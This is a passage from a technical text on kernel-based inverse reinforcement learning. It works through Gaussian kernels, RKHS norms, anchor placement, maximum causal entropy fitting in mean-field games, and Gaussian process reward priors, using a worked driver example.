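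A fixed list of features gives a positive eigenvalue to a finite number of patterns and an eigenvalue of zero to all the others. It cannot represent a pattern whose eigenvalue is zero, however large the norm. A Gaussian kernel gives every pattern on a finite set of distinct points a positive eigenvalue, so it can represent any reward on those points, although some rewards require a large norm.

### The driver's reward on four points

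The reward that the additive features could not represent illustrates the difference numerically. It is 1 for driving fast on a clear road, −1 for driving fast near the police and 0 for driving slowly. Each situation has two attributes, fast and near, each equal to 0 or 1. The squared distance between two situations is the number of attributes on which they differ, so a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 has only three values: 1 for identical situations, e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.607 when one attribute differs and e^(−1) ≈ 0.368 when both do.

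The four-by-four matrix of these values has the following eigenvectors, each of length 1.

| Pattern | Clear, fast | Clear, slow | Police near, fast | Police near, slow | Eigenvalue | Price (1/eigenvalue) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 2.58 | 0.39 |
| Speed | ½ | −½ | ½ | −½ | 0.632 | 1.58 |
| Police | −½ | −½ | ½ | ½ | 0.632 | 1.58 |
| Interaction | −½ | ½ | ½ | −½ | 0.155 | 6.46 |

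The speed and police patterns are main effects: each depends on only one attribute. The driver's reward is minus the police pattern minus the interaction pattern. On a clear road, for example, driving fast gets ½ + ½ = 1 and driving slowly gets ½ − ½ = 0. The reward's squared norm is therefore 1.58 + 6.46 = 8.04.

The same reward can be written as a sum of kernel functions, with coefficients of 4.02 at the clear-fast point, −2.44 at clear-slow, −4.02 at near-fast and 2.44 at near-slow. This sum reproduces all four reward values exactly, even though nobody supplied the product fast × near as a feature.

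An interaction adds about four times as much squared norm as a main effect of equal size. A Gaussian kernel on yes-or-no attributes is a product of one factor per attribute, so each further attribute in an interaction multiplies the squared norm by 4.08. A three-way interaction therefore adds about 17 times as much as a main effect. A designer using this kernel with Choi and Kim's 31 attributes would have to choose σ, which sets the squared norm for all 465 pairs at once, but would not have to choose which pairs to include.

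| Width σ | Price of the interaction relative to a main effect | Squared norm of the driver's reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.36 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 8.04 |
| 2 | 16.0 | 76.9 |

As σ shrinks towards 0, all four situations become unrelated and every pattern receives the same penalty, which amounts to giving each state-action pair its own weight. When σ is large, the penalty on interactions is so high that the fit will include little of them unless the evidence is strong.

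Penalising the norm shrinks some patterns in the fitted reward more than others. Suppose someone could measure the reward directly at the four points and chose r to minimise the squared error plus 0.1 times the squared norm. This is kernel ridge regression, and it multiplies the amount of each pattern by λₘ/(λₘ + 0.1). The police pattern keeps 86 per cent of its size and the interaction keeps 61 per cent. The fitted reward then favours driving fast by 0.61 on a clear road and driving slowly by 0.61 near the police, whereas both true differences are 1. With ten measurements at each point, the differences rise to 0.94. The additive features give differences of 0 regardless of the number of measurements.

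Some kernels also exclude reward functions. Adding a kernel on speed to a separate kernel on police, instead of multiplying them, gives the simplest of what Hofmann and colleagues call ANOVA kernels. On the four points, its eigenvalue for the interaction is exactly zero, so, like the additive list, it cannot represent the interaction in this driver's reward.

### What universality guarantees

A kernel is universal on a closed and bounded set if its RKHS contains functions that approximate any continuous function on the set with a maximum error as small as one likes. Hofmann and colleagues report Steinwart's result that kernels of the form Σₙ aₙ (z · z′)ⁿ are universal if every coefficient aₙ is positive. When the input is a single number x, for example, this holds because the features include every power of x, and polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval. The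 Gaussian kernel is universal too. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which infers a human demonstrator's value function rather than the reward, gives this property as a reason for using such kernels.

If the true reward is continuous, a universal class always contains an approximation good enough to plan with. When an approximate reward is within ε of the true one everywhere, the best policy for the approximation loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) under the true reward. Abbeel and Ng's bound for misspecified features multiplies the error by the same factor.

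Many natural rules are not continuous. If the reward for speeding drops from 1 to −1 at exactly two car-lengths from a police car, every continuous function of distance is wrong by at least 1 somewhere near the threshold.

A continuous reward may lie outside the RKHS even if the RKHS can approximate it. For example, a Gaussian RKHS on an interval does not contain the constant reward 1. Its functions extend beyond the interval, where they are determined by their values on it and tend to zero far away, so none of them can equal 1 throughout the interval. As approximations to such a reward improve, their norms grow without limit, so a method that penalises the norm has to trade accuracy against it. Universality does not determine how fast the norms grow or how many anchor points a good approximation needs. It also does not help with choosing the kernel. The Gaussian is universal at every width,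 but the squared norm of the driver's reward is more than thirty times as large at σ = 2 as at σ = 0.5.

Universality does not depend on the demonstrations. A class that can approximate the true reward can also approximate every other continuous reward that explains the same behaviour, so universality does not determine which of them is the true one.

### Where the anchor points must go

An RKHS can have infinitely many dimensions, so it is not obvious that a computer can search it. In ordinary supervised learning, the representer theorem removes the difficulty. Suppose a learner minimises

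C( f(z₁), …, f(zₙ) ) + Ω(‖f‖)

where C is any loss that depends on f only through its values at the n data points, and Ω is a penalty that strictly increases with the norm. Then every minimiser has the form f = Σᵢ αᵢ k(·, zᵢ), with anchors at the data points and nowhere else.

To prove this, we split f into a weighted sum of the functions k(·, zᵢ) and a remainder orthogonal to all of them. By the reproducing property, the remainder's value at zᵢ is its inner product with k(·, zᵢ), which is zero, so dropping the remainder leaves the loss unchanged. The squared norm of f is the sum of the squared norms of the two parts, so dropping a non-zero remainder lowers the penalty. A minimiser must therefore have zero remainder. Without a penalty, some minimisers may have a non-zero remainder, but removing it gives another minimiser that is a weighted sum of the k(·, zᵢ).

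In IRL, the data points are the demonstrated state-action pairs, but the loss also depends on the reward at other pairs. The log-likelihood of a recorded decision, Q(s, a) − V(s), depends on the rewards for actions the expert did not take and on the future rewards that each action could lead to. Because the noisy expert takes every action with positive probability, the log-likelihood depends on the reward at every pair that any sequence of actions could reach from s.

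Hofmann and colleagues deal with the first part of this problem in models that predict one of several possible outputs for each input. The loss there depends on the outputs that did not occur, so their version of the theorem puts an anchor at each observed input combined with every possible output. The same proof covers IRL if the set of anchors grows to include everything reachable. Let R be the set of all pairs that are reachable from the demonstrated states. A remainder orthogonal to k(·, z) for every z in R is zero throughout R, so it changes neither Q nor V at any demonstrated state. The best reward therefore has the form

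r = Σ α_z k(·, z), summing over all z in R

Leaving out the undemonstrated anchors can greatly increase the norm required to express the same preferences. Suppose the driver always goes fast on a clear road and slowly near the police, so the record contains only two of the four points. The smallest-norm reward under which each choice beats its alternative by 1 has coefficients of 3.23 at the two demonstrated points and −3.23 at the other two, with a squared norm of 6.46. The negative coefficients lower the reward of the actions the driver did not take. With anchors only at the two demonstrated points, the same preferences require a coefficient of 6.46 at each, and the squared norm is 114. A penalised fit restricted to those anchors would therefore produce much weaker preferences.

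Published methods put anchors at points the expert never visited. *Reward Shaping for Human Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) inferred rewards from people playing a 15-second game in which they touched targets with a mouse cursor. Each expert played twice, which gave 900 observations, but the kernel expansion has an anchor at each of the 3,456 distinct combinations of feature values. Anahtarci and colleagues model drivers who choose between two routes at four levels of congestion, and use all eight state-action pairs as anchors.

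Anahtarci and colleagues maximise the likelihood without penalising the norm, but the gradient leads to the same expansion. As with fixed features, it is the expert's feature expectation minus the model's, which here is

Σ ( ρ_E(z) − ρ_r(z) ) k(·, z), summing over all state-action pairs z

where ρ_E and ρ_r are the occupancy measures of the expert and of the policy for the current reward. Every step adds a multiple of k(·, z) for each pair that the two policies visit with different frequency, whether or not the expert ever visited it. Starting from r = 0, the search never leaves the span of these functions.

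With finitely many states and actions, the expansion has at most one term per state-action pair, so the reward needs only finitely many coefficients even though the RKHS is infinite-dimensional. If the kernel is Gaussian and each pair has a different description, those coefficients can reproduce any reward on the finite set. When states are continuous, R is usually infinite, and the modeler has to choose a manageable set of anchors, known as inducing points in work on Gaussian processes.

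The choice of anchors also determines how the reward behaves away from them. Alkır and colleagues tested their kernel reward on a simulated market in which customers stay with one of two service providers or switch to the other. Each customer has a current provider and a preferred one, which makes four states and eight state-action pairs. The reward also depends on the providers' market shares, and all eight anchors use the shares in the demonstrations, 70 per cent and 30 per cent. Because a Gaussian kernel is a product of one factor per coordinate, changing the shares multiplies all eight kernel functions by the same number. With the kernel width of 0.9 that they used, swapping the shares multiplies the functions by 0.82.

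The model's separate term for each state is the same for both actions, so when the shares swap, the difference in immediate reward between staying and changing shrinks by 18 per cent in every state, whatever the fitted coefficients. In the true reward, however, popularity and a built-in bias together favour provider 1 by 0.115 at the demonstrated shares and provider 2 by 0.015 when the shares are swapped, before any penalty for switching or for using the less preferred provider. Adding anchors at other market shares would not change a norm-penalised fit, because the likelihood depends only on the reward at the demonstrated shares and the smallest-norm solution gives those anchors no weight.

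## Fitting a kernel reward by maximum causal entropy

Once the anchor points are set, the learner must still find their coefficients. Anahtarci and colleagues do this by gradient ascent on a likelihood, and they prove that the ascent converges. They designed the algorithm for large populations, but almost all of it also applies to a single agent such as the driver.

### The population and the data

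The malware example was a mean-field game, a model of a population so large that no single agent can affect it. An agent's rewards and transition probabilities may depend on d, the share of the population in each state. In equilibrium, the policy is a best response to d, and d stays constant when every agent follows the policy.

The inverse problem is simpler than the game because the learner observes the equilibrium distribution d_E and holds it fixed, which leaves an ordinary MDP with the transition probabilities that apply at d_E. The only added requirement is that the fitted policy must keep the population's distribution at d_E. In an earlier paper, *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024), the same researchers assumed a reward linear in fixed features. The problem is not convex in the policy, so they made it convex by optimising over occupancy measures. For kernel rewards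 they use Lagrange multipliers instead, and assume that the learner knows d_E and the expert's feature expectation exactly.

### The multipliers become the reward

Write zₜ for the state and action at time t, together with d_E. The fitted policy has the greatest causal entropy among all policies that satisfy

E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ k(·, zₜ) ] = μ_E

E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ 1{sₜ = s} ] = d_E(s) / (1 − γ), for every state s

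The first line equates two functions in the RKHS. By the reproducing property, the policy and the expert therefore earn the same return under every reward in the space. The second line keeps the state distribution fixed at d_E. A policy's discounted state occupancy equals the starting distribution plus γ times that occupancy after one more step. If the starting distribution is d_E and the occupancy is d_E/(1 − γ), this equation reduces to the condition that one step leaves d_E unchanged.

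Each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier. The state constraints need one number λ(s) per state. The first constraint is an equation in the RKHS, so its multiplier is a function h in the RKHS. Let θ = (λ, h), and let f(s, a) be the combined feature, which consists of an indicator for the state s and the kernel function k(·, z). Write F(π) for the expected discounted sum of f under a policy, and F_E for the expert's. The dual has the same form as for fixed features:

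D(θ) = max over π of { H(π) + ⟨θ, F(π) − F_E⟩ }

The part that depends on π is the causal entropy plus the expected return under the reward

r_θ(s, a) = λ(s) + h(s, a, d_E)

The best policy for a given θ is therefore the noisy expert of the soft Bellman equations with reward r_θ. Anahtarci and colleagues drop the factor 1/(1 − γ) from the state constraint in writing out this dual. Anyone implementing the method needs to restore it, because the state occupancies sum to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9, while the population shares sum to 1.

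### The ascent loop

Each round of the algorithm has four steps:

1. Solve the soft Bellman equations for r_θ by starting from any V and repeatedly recomputing Q from V and V from Q. Every pass shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ, so with γ = 0.9, 22 passes reduce it tenfold.
2. Compute the policy π_θ from Q and V.
3. Solve a linear system for the occupancy measure ρ_θ of that policy, starting from d_E.
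4. Add η( ρ_E(s) − ρ_θ(s) ) to each λ(s) and η( ρ_E(z) − ρ_θ(z) ) to each anchor's coefficient, where η is the step size and ρ(s) is the total occupancy of state s.

The noisy driver from before speeds 73 per cent of the time on a clear road and 27 per cent near the police. The model starts at θ = 0, where it speeds half the time everywhere. The expert's occupancy exceeds the model's by 1.16 at clear-fast and near-slow, and falls short by 1.16 at the other two points. These differences are a multiple of the interaction pattern, so the first step already changes the reward in the right direction. With the Gaussian kernel of width 1 and η = 1, this step makes the reward for driving fast 0.36 higher than for driving slowly on a clear road and 0.36 lower near the police, compared with true differences of 1.

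### Why the likelihood is concave

The loop performs gradient ascent on the discounted log-likelihood of the expert's actions, J(θ) = Σ ρ_E(s, a) log π_θ(a | s). Anahtarci and colleagues derive its gradient and prove that a point with zero gradient solves both the dual problem and the original one. A short calculation gives more. Write J as the expert's expected sum of γᵗ( Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ) ), and replace Q by the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

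J(θ) = E_E[ Σₜ γᵗ r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) ] + E_E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹ V(sₜ₊₁) ] − E_E[ Σₜ γᵗ V(sₜ) ]

The last two sums contain the same terms, except that only the final sum includes t = 0. What remains is

J(θ) = ⟨θ, F_E⟩ − E[ V_θ(s₀) ]

For the noisy driver, the expected return is 2.3 and the initial soft value is 8.1, so the log-likelihood should be −5.8. Adding up the log-probabilities directly gives the same number.

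The first term of J(θ) is linear in θ. The soft value is the maximum, over all policies, of entropy plus expected return, so it is convex for the same reason as the fixed-feature dual, and J is concave. Since J(θ) = −D(θ), gradient ascent on the likelihood is the same computation as gradient descent on the dual. The gradient of J is F_E − F(π_θ).

Anahtarci and colleagues prove that the gradient tends to zero. Concavity strengthens this result because it makes every point with zero gradient a global maximum. If a maximiser θ* exists and the step size η is small enough, then by the standard bound for concave functions, J is also within ‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / (2ηn) of its maximum after n steps.

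### How large a step is safe

A fixed step size works if the gradient changes slowly. A function is L-smooth if moving θ by some distance changes the gradient by at most L times that distance. Step sizes up to 1/L are then safe.

Before bounding the change in the gradient, Anahtarci and colleagues have to show that there is one. The multiplier h may have infinitely many dimensions, and Q has no explicit formula, only an equation that it solves. The notion of derivative they need is Fréchet differentiability, which means that a small change in θ changes Q by a linear amount plus an error that shrinks faster than the change itself. They write the soft Bellman equations as Q − T_θ(Q) = 0, where T_θ(Q) is the right-hand side, and apply the implicit function theorem. The theorem requires the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to Q to be invertible. That derivative is I − γM, where M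 holds the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next under the current policy. Since the rows of M add up to 1 and γ is below 1, the inverse exists and equals I + γM + γ²M² + …

Their smoothness constant is

L = K²/(1 − γ)² × ( 2γ/(1 − γ) + 1 )

where K is the largest norm of the combined feature f. With a Gaussian kernel, the state indicator and the kernel function each contribute 1, so K² = 2. When γ = 0.9, L is 200 × 19 = 3,800, and the largest step that the theorem covers is about 0.00026. In their traffic-routing experiment they used 0.003, which is eleven times larger. The run converged, but the theorem does not cover it.

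The last line of Anahtarci and colleagues' proof averages over the expert's occupancy measure as if it summed to 1, but it sums to 1/(1 − γ). With that factor restored, their argument gives L = 38,000. The published value of 3,800 is still valid, because the only nonlinear term in J is the initial soft value, and their own intermediate bounds give that term a smoothness constant of K²/(1 − γ)³, or 2,000. Step sizes up to 0.0005 are therefore safe.

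Even 2,000 can be far too cautious. To find the curvature of J in a given direction, take the rate at which Q changes in that direction for each action. The curvature is the variance of that rate across actions, summed with discounting over the states the model visits. If the actions lead to similar futures, most of the change in Q is common to all of them and adds nothing to the variance. The driver's speed does not affect the future, and the curvature is at most 2, so a step of 0.5 is safe. Near the solution, that step reduces the error in the driver's preference tenfold in about 14 rounds, while a step of 0.00026 would need about 29,000.

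### What convergence establishes

When the gradient is zero, the model matches the expert's features. If the true reward also belongs to the RKHS, the fitted policy earns as much true reward as the expert. Anahtarci and colleagues conclude that, in this case, the policy and d_E form an equilibrium of the true game.

None of this requires r_θ to equal the true reward. Different rewards can produce the same policy, and the starting point of the ascent affects which of those rewards it reaches. The parameters are also not unique for a given reward, because with a Gaussian kernel on finitely many points, any function of the state can be moved from λ to h without changing r_θ.

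Alkır and colleagues describe the fitted policy as an equilibrium under the recovered reward, but their proof concerns the true reward. Under the recovered reward, the fitted policy is optimal only if the objective includes entropy. An agent that maximised the recovered reward alone would always take the higher-valued action, and a population of such agents would generally not stay at d_E.

### The finite-horizon likelihood

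Anahtarci and colleagues also treat games that last T steps. The population's distribution changes over time, and each step has its own parameters θₜ = (λₜ, hₜ). They call a log-likelihood form "structurally unavailable" in this setting. They argue that a zero gradient would make the features match only in total over all the steps, while the constraints require a match at every step. They omit the proof, saying it follows the infinite-horizon proof.

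Repeating the cancellation with separate parameters gives a different answer. With V_T = 0 after the last step,

J(θ₀, …, θ_{T−1}) = Σₜ γᵗ ⟨θₜ, E_E[ fₜ(sₜ, aₜ) ]⟩ − E[ V₀(s₀) ]

and the gradient with respect to θₜ is γᵗ times the difference between the expert's and the model's expected features at step t. A zero gradient therefore forces a match at every step. J is again minus the dual, so the likelihood form does exist.

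When all the steps share one θ, the model matches the feature expectations only in total. Suppose a driver makes two undiscounted choices, speeding with probability 0.73 the first time and 0.27 the second, and the only feature is speeding. A shared weight has to match the expected total of 1, so it is 0, and the model gives speeding a probability of 0.5 at both steps. With a separate weight for each step, the gradient is zero at weights of 1 and −1, and the model reproduces both probabilities.

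This agrees with earlier work. Gleave and Toyer assume a finite horizon and time-dependent policies, and they present maximum likelihood as a second way to formulate the same problem. In their introduction, Anahtarci and colleagues describe earlier log-likelihood methods as restricted to finite horizons. Their finite-horizon algorithm needs no correction, because the dual it descends is the negative of the likelihood. It is also simpler than the infinite-horizon version, because a single backward pass from V_T = 0 gives the soft values, so proving that they are differentiable does not require the implicit function theorem.

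### Matching mean embeddings

The feature expectation of a policy is a sum of kernel functions weighted by the policy's occupancy measure:

μ(π) = Σ ρ_π(z) k(·, z)

Apart from the fact that the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ) and not 1, this is the kernel mean embedding of the distribution of state-action pairs, which represents a whole distribution as one function in the RKHS. If δ(z) = ρ_π(z) − ρ_E(z), the squared distance between two embeddings is

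‖μ(π) − μ_E‖² = Σ Σ δ(z) δ(z′) k(z, z′)

A kernel is strictly positive definite if this double sum is zero only when every δ(z) is zero. The Gaussian kernel has this property on distinct points. On a finite space, matching the embeddings then forces the two occupancy measures to be equal. The occupancy measure determines the policy in every visited state, since π(a | s) is ρ(s, a) divided by the total occupancy of s. Only the expert's behaviour therefore satisfies the constraint, so maximizing entropy does not affect which behaviour is selected.

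The additive fit to the driver's reward matched both additive features perfectly, but it violates the kernel constraint because the distance between its embedding and the expert's is 0.91 under the Gaussian kernel of width 1.

But any strictly positive definite kernel then gives the same fitted policy as a separate reward for every state-action pair. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved the corresponding result for unrestricted rewards, that learning a reward without any penalty and then planning with it, with entropy in the objective, reproduces the expert's occupancy measure exactly. The kernel still affects how fast the ascent learns each pattern and the reward at points outside the finite set, such as other population distributions.

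### Finite data and the norm penalty

Exact matching is a poor goal when the learner has only a sample of the expert's behaviour. Ho and Ermon point out that in a large environment, most state-action pairs never appear in the sample. A policy that matches the sample exactly must avoid all of these pairs. Without a penalty in the fit, a Gaussian kernel does not prevent this, no matter how similar an unseen pair is to a demonstrated one.

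Often no policy can match the record. Suppose that by chance the record has police near the driver for 5.2 of the discounted total of 10, when the true figure is 5. The driver's speed has no effect on the police, so every policy gives 5. The gradient for λ(near) is therefore 0.2 in every round, and λ(near) rises without limit. This never changes the policy, because the reward for police being near is the same at both speeds.

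Random transitions make some mismatch of this kind almost certain in a finite sample. J then has no upper bound, so the convergence proof, which needs one, does not apply. An error e in the expert's features adds ⟨θ, e⟩ to the objective, and this term can grow without limit as θ grows. Smoothness therefore does not guarantee the robustness to estimation error that Anahtarci and colleagues suggest it provides. The ordinary log-likelihood of the recorded actions avoids this unbounded growth because it depends only on the policy and cannot exceed zero. However, the cancellation that made J concave holds only on average over the random transitions, so this log-likelihood may not be concave on a finite sample.

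A penalty on the norm stops the drift. If the learner subtracts (c/2)‖θ‖² from J, the runaway λ(near) settles at 0.2/c. The penalty also changes what the fit tries to match. Leaving the state multipliers aside, the problem is to maximise over h the quantity

−max over π of { H(π) + ⟨h, μ(π) − μ_E⟩ } − (c/2)‖h‖²

Entropy is concave in the occupancy measure, as Ho and Ermon prove, so we may exchange the order of optimisation and solve for h first. The solution is h = (μ_E − μ(π))/c. Substituting it back leaves a problem for the policy alone:

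minimise over π: −H(π) + ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖² / (2c)

A penalty on the distance between embeddings replaces the exact constraint, and a larger c loosens the match. The fitted reward is the remaining mismatch, smoothed by the kernel and divided by c, so it is high near points that the expert visits more than the model does. If the penalty on h is c‖h‖, without the square, the policy instead maximises entropy subject to a distance of at most c.

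The table gives the penalised fit, using the Gaussian kernel of width 1, for a driver who always speeds on a clear road and always slows near the police. The police are nearby half the time.

| Penalty c | Fitted reward gap between the two speeds | Probability of the expert's choice | Remaining distance between embeddings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1.43 |
| 0.1 | 1.94 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
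| 0.01 | 3.71 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| 0 | grows without limit | approaches 1 | approaches 0 |

Ho and Ermon prove a general version of this relationship. Each convex penalty on the reward corresponds to a particular way of measuring the mismatch between occupancy measures. For linear rewards with weights of length at most 1, the mismatch is the Euclidean distance between feature expectations. The kernel counterpart is the largest difference in return between the policy and the expert under any reward of norm at most 1, which equals ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖. When the occupancies are rescaled to sum to 1, this is the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard distance between distributions. An imitation method can minimise that distance directly, without computing a reward. Norm-penalised kernel IRL solves nearly the same problem, with the distance squared and an entropy term added, and it also returns h.

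### Replacing the discount factor

Discounting makes repeated passes through the soft Bellman equations converge. The average-reward games of Alkır and colleagues have no discounting, so the usual proof of convergence doesn't apply. Values in these games are also defined only up to a constant, because adding the same number to every state's value doesn't change any choice.

They replace discounting with a minorisation condition. It requires a fixed set of non-negative numbers ξ(s′), with a total strictly between 0 and 1, such that

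P(s′ | s, a) ≥ ξ(s′) for every state s, action a and population distribution

So at each step there is some probability that the next state comes from a fixed distribution, whatever the agent does. That part of the future has the same value for every action, so it cannot affect a choice. Alkır and colleagues subtract it, leaving transition weights P − ξ that add up to κ = 1 − Σ ξ(s′), which is below 1. With these weights in the soft Bellman equations, each pass multiplies the error by at most κ, where before the bound was γ.

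The log-likelihood simplifies as in the discounted case:

J(θ) = ⟨θ, F_E⟩ − Σ ξ(s) V_θ(s)

where F_E is now a long-run average. The last sum is the highest average of reward plus entropy that any policy can achieve. It is convex in θ, so J is concave here too.

The condition is demanding because some state must be reachable in one step from every state, under every action. The malware game that Alkır and colleagues used for fixed features fails it. Repairing always leads to severity 0, while an agent at the maximum severity that does nothing stays there, so no state is reachable in both cases. For the kernel test, they used the market with two service providers and designed it to meet the condition. With probability 0.2, a customer's next state is drawn uniformly from all four states, which gives ξ = 0.05 for each state and κ = 0.8.

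### The consumer-choice test

The true reward in this market is nonlinear in the providers' shares. It includes a logarithm and a square of the chosen provider's share, a small bonus for provider 1, and penalties of 0.3 for switching and 0.1 for using the less preferred provider. In equilibrium, customers switch only if they are with provider 2 and prefer provider 1.

The population shares alone determine what customers who prefer provider 1 do, much as they determined the whole policy in the malware game. For customers who prefer provider 2, the shares are consistent with both everyone staying and everyone switching at each step. The kernel features are needed to tell these two behaviors apart, so this example is a more informative test than the malware game.

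Alkır and colleagues fitted four state terms and eight kernel coefficients with 80,000 steps of gradient ascent, starting from zero. The fitted probabilities of the expert's actions were as follows.

| Current provider | Preferred provider | Population share | Expert's action | Fitted probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | Stay | 0.998 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 | Stay | 0.970 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | Switch | 0.935 |
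| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | Stay | 0.969 |

The largest error, 0.065, is in the state that holds only 5 per cent of the population and so contributes least to the gradient. As in the malware game, the expert never varies, so the likelihood has no finite maximiser, and the gaps in Q grow without bound as J approaches its upper limit of 0. The run stopped at J = −0.0197, and with more steps the error would have kept falling, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps. The 0.065 therefore depends on when the researchers stopped the run and doesn't measure what the kernel class can represent.

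The convergence theorem still applies, because it needs only an upper bound on J. It guarantees that the smallest gradient norm over the run is at most 0.14, and the final gradient norm was 0.016. The step size was 0.0009, just below the limit of 0.00098 given by the published smoothness constant. The simplified form of J gives a constant about eighteen times smaller, which raises the limit enough to allow a step size of 0.017. With that step size, the run would have made similar progress in under 5,000 steps.

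The fitted reward has no natural scale either. Under the true reward, the expert's action is better than the alternative by between 0.15 and 0.75 in long-run value, depending on the state. With gaps of that size, an expert in the soft Bellman model would choose the better action 54 to 68 per cent of the time. To imitate an expert who always chooses it, the fit had already widened the gaps to between 2.7 and 6.3 when it stopped. The gaps grew by a factor of about 8 in one state and 17 in another, so dividing the fitted reward by a constant would not recover the true trade-offs. A norm penalty would give the fit a finite solution, but the scale would then depend on the penalty.

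## Gaussian process rewards

One way to choose the size of a norm penalty is to start from a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions that describes how plausible each one is before anyone sees a demonstration. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the likelihood of the demonstrations. In 2011, Levine and colleagues used a Gaussian process as the prior in a method they named Gaussian process inverse reinforcement learning (GPIRL).

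### The norm penalty as a prior

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. In GPIRL, every reward value has a prior mean of 0 and the kernel gives the covariances, so similar situations probably have similar rewards. If u lists the rewards at n points and K is the matrix of kernel values between them, the log prior density is

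log P(u) = −½ uᵀK⁻¹u − ½ log |K| − (n/2) log 2π

where |K| is the determinant of K. The first term is the norm penalty. The kernel expansion that takes the values u at these points has coefficients α = K⁻¹u, and its squared RKHS norm is αᵀKα = uᵀK⁻¹u. If the kernel is fixed, the other two terms are constants, so the most probable reward maximises the log-likelihood minus half the squared norm.

That is the penalised fit with c = 1. Multiplying the kernel by β gives every reward value a prior variance of β and divides the squared norm by β, so c = 1/β. For a driver with ten recorded decisions, half of them near the police, the earlier fits with penalties of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 are the most probable rewards under prior variances of 1, 10 and 100. Choosing the penalty therefore means guessing how large the rewards are.

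The equivalence applies to the best estimate but not to the whole distribution. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) reviews the result that the mean of a Gaussian process, given its values at some points, is the function in the RKHS with the smallest norm that passes through those values. But if the RKHS is infinite-dimensional, a random draw from the process lies outside it with probability one. Under suitable conditions, the draws belong to a slightly larger space that includes rougher functions, so the prior does not assume that the true reward has a finite RKHS norm.

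### Reward values at inducing points

GPIRL learns the rewards u at a limited set of inducing points and fills in the rest. Write k(x) for the list of kernel values between a state x and the inducing points. Given u, the reward at x is Gaussian with

mean k(x)ᵀK⁻¹u and variance k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x)

An exact treatment would average the likelihood over this distribution, but the average has no closed form because the rewards enter the likelihood through the soft Bellman equations. Levine and colleagues set the variance to zero, so the reward equals the mean everywhere.

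This approximation discards uncertainty about the reward, as the driver's four situations show. Suppose there are inducing points at every situation except driving slowly near the police, and these three points have their true rewards of 1, 0 and −1. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the reward at the fourth point has a mean of −0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.63, while its true value is 0. GPIRL would plan as if the reward were known to be −0.97. In practice, demonstrations of slowing near the police would pull the three learned values away from the true rewards used here.

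The number of inducing points determines most of the computation time spent on the kernel. Each optimisation step inverts K, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of points. On a grid of 1,024 states, using 128 inducing points instead of one per state makes the inversion about 500 times faster, and the remaining kernel work grows only linearly with the number of states. Levine and colleagues placed points at every state in the demonstrations, then added random states up to a chosen total. A reward with two constant regions needs only two well-placed points, but the designer doesn't know in advance where those regions are.

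### Learning which features matter

The kernel in GPIRL has a separate relevance weight λⱼ for each feature:

k(x, x′) = β exp( −½ Σⱼ λⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)² )

A weight of λ corresponds to a width of 1/√λ in that feature. When the weight is zero, states that differ only in that feature have the same reward. The designer can therefore supply many features and let the fit discard some. GPIRL chooses u, the weights and β together by maximising

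log P(D | r) + log P(u | λ, β) + log P(λ, β)

where r is the reward that u implies and the last term is a prior on the kernel's parameters. Now that the kernel can change, the term −½ log |K| matters. It is larger when the rewards at different inducing points are strongly correlated, so it favours kernels with few relevant features.

If nothing restrains it, the term −½ log |K| ruins the fit. In ordinary regression the data fix the values of the function, but here u is free. Setting u = 0 removes the norm term and still leaves a finite log-likelihood, which is −6.93 for ten decisions between two speeds. Meanwhile, −½ log |K| keeps growing with the width. On the driver's four points with β = 1, it is 0.9 at width 1, 3.0 at width 2 and 9.2 at width 10. The optimum would therefore be a reward of zero everywhere.

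Levine and colleagues prevent this in two ways. They treat the positions of the inducing points as slightly noisy, which keeps any two points from being perfectly correlated as long as at least one feature has a positive weight. They also add −½ tr(K⁻²) to the objective, which penalises inducing points whose values nearly determine one another. On the driver's four points, without the position noise, widening the kernel from 1 to 2 raises this penalty from 23 to about 2,600, far more than the 2.1 gained from the determinant. A further penalty, Σ log(λⱼ + 1), favours small relevance weights.

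The collapse comes from maximising over u. Averaging over u would avoid it, because an average of the demonstrations' probabilities can't exceed 1. Qiao and Beling's parallel method, from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012), approximates this average when choosing the kernel. They model the expert's choices as noisy comparisons of Q values, which they compute by assuming that the observed actions remain optimal in the future. Q is then linear in the reward, so for a fixed kernel the search for the most probable reward is convex. GPIRL has no such guarantee, and learning the kernel generally makes its objective non-convex.

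### Rewards with abrupt changes

A Gaussian kernel has the same resolution everywhere, which suits smooth rewards. The police rule is constant over most distances and changes abruptly at two car-lengths. For rewards like this, Levine and colleagues pass each feature through a sigmoid before comparing states:

w(x) = 1 / (1 + exp( −(x − m)/ℓ ))

With m = 2 and ℓ = 0.1, distances of 1.5 and 2.5 car-lengths become 0.01 and 0.99, while 5 and 10 car-lengths both become 1. The warped kernel therefore lets the reward change quickly around two car-lengths and keeps it almost constant at larger distances. The fitting procedure estimates m and ℓ for each feature along with everything else. Warping the kernel is more flexible than fitting a sigmoid to the reward, because the reward can still vary in any nonlinear way near the threshold.

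The warp makes the optimisation harder. As ℓ shrinks, the gradient with respect to the threshold m disappears, so m can stay at a bad initial value. Levine and colleagues needed random restarts to find a good solution consistently.

### Objectworld and the highway

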